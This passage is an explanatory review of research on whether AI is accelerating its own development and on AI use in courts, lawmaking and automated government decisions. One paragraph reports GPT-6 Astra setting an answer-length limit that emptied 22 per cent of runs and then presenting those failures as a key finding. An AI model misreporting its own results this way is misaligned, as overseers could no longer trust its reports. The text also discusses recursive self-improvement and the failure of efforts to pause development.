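Limited computing power could still slow a fully automated laboratory, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They used the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. An elasticity of 2 means that if computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies use 2 per cent more of it per worker.

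Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in research, and computing power is fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, ten times as many researchers do 4.3 times as much research, and a hundred times as many do 30 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increases multiply research by only 1.8 and 1.98, and no number of researchers can more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is plausible if the elasticity is above 1 and ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require better algorithms to make discoveries so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible.

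Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computing power. But the companies were also building larger models, so each experiment near the size of the best models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

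The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company had always spent a third as much on research as on training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which makes the estimate of −0.10 especially doubtful. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently. The paper is more useful for showing that researchers need to find out how reliably small experiments predict what will work in large models.

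### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves, which avoided the need to estimate how labour and computing power combine. They measured improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

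Their condition multiplies three elasticities. The first is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put it at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. On Epoch's data, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. The third, how much research effort grows with each added point, is almost unknown, so they calculated how large it would have to be to meet the condition.

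Each extra point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, 6.5 extra points multiply research effort by about 2.5, roughly what the next equal improvement in algorithms requires. The four points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have to make OpenAI's research about 75 per cent more productive.

They then estimated how much AI had actually contributed. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

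The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges it very unlikely that the company would be equally happy to have no AI and employees who worked four times as fast, including in meetings. A twofold gain would be only 4.4 per cent per point. The engineers were also describing their own work, while research depends on computing power as well.

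However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do see signs that the loop is getting stronger. In one comparison of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

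The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. At 1.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 42 per cent. The finding that AI is below the threshold therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

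Even if AI progress passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts because AI will help with some parts of the work much more than others, and the slow parts will then hold back the rest, as Thorstad argued. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at running a hospital.

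### Efficiency, capability and 49 per cent

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, followed the approach of Aghion and his colleagues by dividing AI research into tasks. He objected that in simpler models, enough weak researchers equal one brilliant researcher, so some number of first-year computer science students could outperform the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

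In his model, AI improves in two ways. It becomes more capable when it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient when each unit of computing power gets more done on the tasks it can already do. An explosion requires both, because with efficiency gains alone, research is still slowed by the tasks that only humans can do, and with capability gains alone, companies have to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

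Progress accelerates only if the returns on both kinds of progress exceed 1. The return on efficiency is the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of the companies' research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. On the logarithmic scale he uses, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. At that return, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain that a return of 1 would give.

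The share of research that AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has published a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used time horizons from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. He combined the growth in time horizons with the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, and found that each doubling of the time horizon would let AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs humans. If humans have to do half the work now, they would have to do 20 per cent of it after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. After adjusting for the part of this progress that came from more computing power, he put the return on capability at 3.45.

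Both estimates have wide 95 per cent intervals, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either return could be below 1. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on which estimates he included and how he weighted them, and it describes a simplified model.

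His more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest. The growth estimates he combined range from about 9 per cent a year, which counts only improvements that work equally well in models of any size, to more than threefold a year, which is based on the falling price of using models that anyone can download.

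His high return on capability is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and that METR's 96 tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research. But a short task can be hard for AI if it needs good judgement. For example, an experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to choose which of two promising projects to drop.

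### Why the models disagree

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough in 2026. Tadepalli asked where progress would lead in the long run if AI kept taking over research tasks at recent rates. His 49 per cent is compatible with their finding, because the feedback could be too weak in 2026 and become strong enough later.

Tadepalli acknowledges that he also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 is right, progress would stall even when both of his conditions hold. The omission matters much less if their estimate of 2.58 is right.

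The studies also use different evidence for how AI's abilities turn into research. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of their own productivity, while Tadepalli used the lengths of software tasks. Neither had data on whether progress keeps speeding up at a company that has stopped adding staff and computing power. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean that it does, but every leading company has expanded as fast as it could.

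### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed that each line of code was as useful as before and concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of research productivity because AI makes code so easy to write. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Anthropic's engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day by the third quarter as in 2024. This figure and the earlier one use slightly different base periods, but it is implausible that the company's research became five times as productive in three months.

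Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI leads. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and had Anthropic's own models rate how automated each was. They estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is very rapid automation, but the estimate does not measure how much faster the research went. If Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly and given no help with the rest, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude also helps with work that people lead, which the 26 per cent excludes.

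Surveys have a different weakness, which is that people may badly misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Asked to look back with the same wording, they gave 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. In a 2025 trial, METR let experienced programmers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and not on others. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The trial is a reason to distrust self-reports, but it does not show that current tools are useless, because AI has improved greatly since then.

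For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

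The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders can't check the conclusions properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

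In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the assessment as a sign that, by simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He emphasises that METR saw no clear bottlenecks. But progress can double in speed once and then continue at the new rate. For acceleration to be self-sustaining, progress would have to keep speeding up without more staff or computing power.

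In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow, an outcome he calls "far from inevitable". More capable AI has added much more research labour than he expected, and this labour has sped up progress even though growth in computing power has not accelerated. He concludes that the elasticity of substitution is not near zero, where extra labour would make almost no difference, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. With the elasticity of 0.5 in the earlier example, extra researchers could almost double a company's research, after which more would add almost nothing.

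### Long tasks and good judgement

METR measures time horizons for models from many companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

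The doubling time has also become shorter, which is evidence of acceleration in AI's abilities that steady doubling would not provide. Tadepalli cites METR's earlier figures of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. But developers were also using far more computing power, and one study that Tadepalli uses attributes only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms. The trend could continue for years because companies keep buying chips, and then slow down when they stop.

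Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Self-improvement beyond easily checked work would depend on such tests. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

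Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested AI on its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

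A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why judgement matters in AI research. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Frequent mistakes of this kind could reduce what an automated laboratory learns from its experiments, even if it runs more of them.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score nearly the same on the capabilities index. This is a problem for the 15 per cent threshold, which assumes that a point on the index represents a similar gain in useful research for any model. The models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first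 attempts and had difficulty picking out the main findings.

Epoch's results do not rule out AI speeding up its own development. Epoch studies AI rather than building leading models, and a model that can't replace an employee can still save that employee a lot of time. Failures are also becoming less common. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

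Together these measurements suggest that progress has accelerated in a narrow range of work. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found evidence that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Much of AI research is programming that a computer can check, so this narrow acceleration could sustain the feedback for some time. Whether the feedback could continue without people depends on how much of the remaining research needs judgement, and whether training on checkable tasks also improves models' judgement.

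### Nordhaus's tests and the wider economy

An acceleration that began inside AI companies would eventually affect the rest of the economy if it extended to a broad range of AI abilities. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, proposed ways to detect this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply.

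He asked Quiggin's knife-edge question about companies instead of consumers. As computers and software get cheaper, growth accelerates only if companies can easily use them in place of workers and ordinary machines. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that improve slowly hold growth back.

Nordhaus derived signs that should appear as a singularity approaches. The owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income, information technology should make up a growing share of capital, and growth in productivity and wages should speed up. Most of the signs he tested for were absent. Some trends, such as the rise in capital's share of income, were in the predicted direction, but so slow that he expected them to take about a century to reach the levels his model requires. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

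His data predate the spread of language models, and the later evidence is mixed. A singularity would require workers' share of income to fall, and in late 2025 workers in American business received about 54 per cent of the income it produced, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the computer boom of the late 1990s, which did not lead to a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

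These figures are good evidence that an economic singularity had not begun when they were collected. They are weaker evidence about what comes next, because Nordhaus reached his estimate of a century by extending slow trends, which an acceleration would break. An acceleration would also appear late in national statistics, because a company could double the speed of its AI research for a year, as Anthropic may have done, while almost every other business carried on as before.

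## AI in courts and government, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, lawyers, judges and officials have had language models that handle legal text far better than the software Alarie wrote about in 2016. If legal uncertainty comes mainly from a lack of data and good inference, as he assumed, it should have started to shrink. It could shrink because people predict court decisions better, or because courts decide more consistently, perhaps with machines making some of the decisions. Much of the recent research tests how machines would decide cases.

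### The same cases before judges and machines

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave language models cases that real judges had already decided in experiments. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used a war crimes appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges. The appeal closely followed the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army chief whose support helped Bosnian Serb forces that were attacking Muslim civilians. The judges had to decide whether someone who aids a crime is guilty only if the aid was "specifically directed" towards it.

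Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that required specific direction, which favoured the defendant, and the rest received one that did not require it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no legal relevance, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant, and they gave little weight to the precedent. Law students who decided the same case paid more attention to the precedent and less to the defendant.

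Like the students, OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, even when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy or asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. The journal version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) reports largely the same result for many other models.

A war crimes appeal is far from a judge's ordinary work, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case instead. Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers, and the court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so $500,000 depends on which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a rule. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant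 relationship" to the case, which is a standard. Posner and Saran took that state to be the one where both friends lived.

Daniel Klerman and Spamann had written eight versions of this case, varying the court, the place of the accident and which of the friends deserved more sympathy. They gave each of 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide one version. The judges chose the legally correct state 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic friend. Only older models that do not reason step by step followed the law less often than the judges, and the difference was small.

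The result shows that the newer models can apply clear law to settled facts. The experimenters supplied the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and every legal source, and wrote the case so that it had only one answer under the doctrine. Lawyers often have none of these advantages. The judges decided an imaginary case with nothing at stake, so 52 per cent may understate how well they follow the law in real cases.

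The experiment also shows that what a court will do can differ from what the law requires, although Alarie's argument treats them as the same. If Parker's lawyer had consulted GPT-5 before the hearing, it would have identified the right state. But if judges follow the doctrine only 52 per cent of the time, Parker would still have had almost no idea whether she would get the extra $500,000. A machine that reasons perfectly about law would reduce her uncertainty only if judges started to follow it or if it replaced them.

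### Why consistency can count against a machine

The argument for a consistent machine judge is that similar cases would end the same way, a defendant's charm would make no difference, and people could know the result in advance. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) notes that critics of modern American choice-of-law doctrine have complained for years that it gives judges too much discretion.

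The case against it comes from legal realism, which holds that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and that these departures help the law develop and keep public support. On this view, a machine that never departs from the rules could endanger the rule of law. Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure in the accident case was a mistake. A South Dakota judge who gave weight to something other than the friends' home state may have been using discretion the standard allows.

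That defence is much weaker for Wyoming, where the rule leaves almost no discretion. The defence also requires some evidence that the judges departed from the law in pursuit of justice, because random departures have the drawbacks of discretion without its benefits. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic friend, and Posner and Saran describe their rulings as "rather random".

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner observed that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The comparison counts against AI only if experience helps judges make better decisions when they depart from the law, and neither experiment measured that.

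Posner also objected that AI cannot reliably explain its own decisions, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the result. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) similarly argues that supporters of AI interpretation treat a persuasive answer as proof of a principled process. But legal realists say much the same about judges, whose published reasons may hide their real ones. Posner's stronger argument is institutional. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A judge works within a hierarchy of courts, responds to political and social pressure, and can be held responsible.

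Posner and Saran had Claude, Anthropic's model, draft *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post about their first experiment. Claude suggested using AI where rules should be applied strictly, and they added a note doubting that there were many such cases. That may be true of appeals, but tax offices and benefit agencies apply fixed thresholds and deadlines to millions of people.

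### The same question in different words

A machine judge also has to give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested this in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, which Kolt dates to December 2025. Choi built on a study by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who had checked their results on five scenarios by rewording each prompt 20 times, and he generated 2,000 rewordings of each. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), he found that the models' judgments were unreliable and changed with the wording, in ways that depended on the model, its training, and how the researcher converted its output into an answer.

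This matters in court because each side writes its own question. Suppose a model's answer to a question about an insurance policy favours the homeowner for 60 per cent of possible wordings of the question and the insurer for the rest. If each side tries five wordings at random, the homeowner has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable answer and the insurer has a 92 per cent chance, so both will probably arrive in court with support from the same model.

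Some models gave inconsistent answers even when the wording stayed the same. Posner and Saran recount that Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win each of a set of invented disputes. Although they used the setting that is supposed to minimise random variation, some models were inconsistent on as many as half of the questions.

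These findings are compatible with GPT-5's perfect score. The accident case had a clear answer under the doctrine, and Posner and Saran found that their result mostly held across different prompts and models. When the legal arguments are evenly balanced, a small change in wording can more easily change the answer. Stability on easy cases is therefore weak evidence of stability on hard ones, where people most need to know the law.

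### Finding the missing clause

Grimmelmann and his colleagues argued that no experiment could show whether an AI interpretation is correct, because there is no accessible ground truth about legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoided this problem for contracts. They took real agreements, hid a clause the parties had signed, and asked people and models what the missing clause provided.

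One contract was between a musician and a booking agency. Readers had to decide whether the agency still got its commission after the musician slipped, fell and cancelled a concert. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Readers chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Across three contracts, ordinary people were right 55 per cent of the time, lawyers 59 per cent and six leading models 88 per cent. The models scored 87 per cent on another 119 contracts. Two of them did just as well on contracts filed after their training had ended, so they were not simply reproducing memorised text.

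The models were right 94 per cent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual commercial or legal arrangement, but only 60 per cent of the time when it departed from that arrangement. All six models failed on the same five contracts, and on two of these they all picked the same wrong answer, so a lawyer who checks one model's answer against the other five could still be confident in a wrong answer.

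Arbel and Hoffman also ran a limited test of the problem Choi had raised. For a further set of contracts, they asked the models whether one party should win and, in a separate session, whether the opposing party should. The two answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can reduce legal uncertainty, because people could learn what an incomplete contract probably means before a dispute. But the parties had written down every hidden clause. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the gaps people take to court may involve events nobody foresaw or points the parties deliberately left open. In those cases there may be no agreement to recover.

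They would let judges weigh a model's predictions as evidence that the other side can dispute, not as conclusive, and would let companies name a model in the contract itself. Two companies that agreed in advance to accept a named model's answer to a question in fixed wording would have something close to a complete contract, because they would have consented to the answer even if a court would have reached a different one.

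Progress on law school exams looks less encouraging. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+ on final exams at the University of Maryland. The professors there repeated the test a year later with GPT-5.5, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better. A model that already earns some A+ grades has little room to improve, so this is only a weak sign that AI's legal ability has stalled.

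### Judges, arbitrators and lawmakers

More than 60 per cent of surveyed judges had used AI in their work, according to a Washington Post report quoted by the law blog Althouse (2026), which points out that this counts only those who admitted it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the newspaper that AI instantly produces a chronology of events that would take his clerks up to an hour. Another federal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in his opinion, although the answer did not decide the case. Stanford's Daniel Ho warns in the law school's *All rise for JudgeGPT* that people wrongly treat chatbots as a way to look up ordinary American English, even though companies have tuned them to produce particular kinds of answers.

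*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ambitious use, in which a model helps write the judgment while the judge keeps control of it and responsibility for it. The judge's actual control depends on how often he or she rejects the draft. A court could measure this by publishing how many drafts its judges change and how many of those changes reverse the result.

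Private arbitration has gone further. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The AI proposes an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it takes effect. The parties must agree to the process, which answers some objections to machine judges, though a small builder may have little choice about contract terms.

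Legislators have also begun to use AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft and continually review its laws, and said it expected to legislate much faster. A model could reduce legal uncertainty by finding contradictions in a bill before legislators vote on it. But faster lawmaking also produces more wording that no court has interpreted, so the overall effect could be more uncertainty or less.

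### Cases that do not exist

AI has also added a new kind of uncertainty. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings about AI-invented material had passed 500 entries by November 2025. Posner said in his 2026 lecture that courts were receiving more and more filings with such material. The database includes only what courts notice and write about, so it misses some cases, and part of its growth may come from judges checking more carefully.

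Courts have also relied on faulty AI drafts. In 2025 federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later explained that their staff had used AI to draft them. An invented citation can do more harm in a judgment than in a brief, where it wastes the other side's time, because it can mislead everyone who later relies on the judgment.

Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study in which early chatbots invented material in 58 to 88 per cent of their answers to legal questions. They found that GPT-5 invented nothing, but they had given it the sources. Software can easily detect a fictional case by searching a database of real ones, so this problem should shrink. It is harder to detect when a brief cites a real case for something the court never decided, because someone has to read and understand the case.

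### SyRI, SCHUFA and Robodebt

Governments and companies were automating decisions about people long before language models. The three disputes Markou cites to support his theory all ended in legal defeats for the people who ran the systems, but for different reasons.

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined records on tax, benefits, housing and other matters to identify people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it allowed a serious intrusion without enough openness or protection. The government had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check the calculations. The court did not find that the predictions were inaccurate.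 The government did not appeal.

A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It left a German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The problem was that SCHUFA and the bank had divided the work so that neither had to justify the result, although nobody had shown that the score was wrong.

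Robodebt did far more harm with much simpler technology. From 2015 the Australian government compared people's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, with what they had reported while receiving benefits. The program spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, the program would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove that she had earned nothing in those fortnights.

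In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated in this way was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and in 2021 he approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that lawyers had advised officials as early as 2014 that the method did not comply with the law.

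Robodebt's software correctly divided annual income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, but officials had chosen an unlawful method, ignored warnings and made poor people disprove the results. A much more capable AI might have identified the method as unlawful, but the officials' own lawyers had already told them so. Robodebt gave everyone an immediate and definite answer, but not the just one that Aidid and Alarie promise.

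### Cheaper claims and more of them

AI makes legal work cheaper, though nobody knows by how much. In an experiment that Posner and Saran describe, newer AI tools raised law students' productivity by between about 30 per cent and more than 100 per cent, depending on the task. Researchers have also built chatbots that advise low-income people in Arizona about evictions.

Lower legal costs could reduce or increase the number of lawsuits. Suppose a tenant has a 40 per cent chance of recovering a £1,000 deposit. The claim is worth £400 on average, so spending £600 on a lawyer makes no financial sense. If software prepares the claim for £50, suing is worthwhile. But the landlord can also prepare a defence for £50, and may fight a claim that he would once have settled to avoid the expense.

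More lawsuits would not prove that the law had become less certain. In a hypothetical city, 10,000 tenants a year have a dispute about a deposit, but only 300 can afford to go to court. Suppose AI made claims affordable for everyone and predicted results so well that 9,000 of the disputes settled and the other 1,000 went to court. Filings would more than triple, even though the law had become more predictable and thousands of tenants had recovered money they would have lost.

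Court totals cannot show what effect AI has had, because American federal courts record whether a party has a lawyer but not whether a party used AI, and filings also rise and fall with evictions, debts and changes in the law. Researchers could learn more by giving legal AI to a random half of the people who contact an advice centre, then counting how many in each half settle, sue and win.

### Measuring functional completeness

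Nobody has yet measured whether legal uncertainty as a whole is shrinking. The experiments show that models now answer questions about settled doctrine and conventional contracts quickly and often correctly. They provide much less evidence about new laws and unusual agreements, which the law would also have to cover to be functionally complete.

A direct test would start with a random sample of the questions people bring to lawyers, most of which never reach a court. The system would record an answer and a level of confidence before anyone negotiated or sued. A forecast that depends on disputed points as heavily as Blue J's did for Chemoil would not count as an answer. Researchers would send some of the disputes to judges who could not see the system's answers. They would then count the questions it answered with at least 95 per cent confidence and check whether 95 per cent of those answers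 were right. If the share of questions answered with that confidence and accuracy rose from 50 per cent to 80 and then 95, law would be approaching functional completeness. If the share stopped rising while models kept improving at other work, the remaining uncertainty would probably have causes that better inference cannot remove.

The same test should include questions about statutes less than a year old, since a system that does well only on old law would always be out of date. It should also put each question to several models, worded as each side would word it. If the answer changes with the wording, the client is still uncertain, even when the model gives each answer with high confidence.

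Researchers could also repeat the accident experiment with judges using AI. If far more than 52 per cent of them chose the legally correct state, and judges without AI still did not, that would be good evidence that AI was making courts more predictable. The experiment would need some cases in which the AI is wrong, to show whether the judges were applying the law or copying the AI.

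## Whether AI can be restrained and whether law must be remade, 2023 to 2026

Two claims in the combined argument would remain untested even if a machine could answer practically every legal question. The first is that nothing people do will permanently stop superintelligence, and the second is that only complete law could govern it. Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners and AI companies argued about the first claim, while legal scholars began to work out what laws would be needed to govern superintelligent machines.

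### Rivalry between companies and states

Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban, and the first large campaign for a pause failed, as he would have expected. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

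A simple game shows why companies might carry on even if they would all prefer to stop. In the table, higher numbers are better for the company making the choice, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Each company gains a point by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

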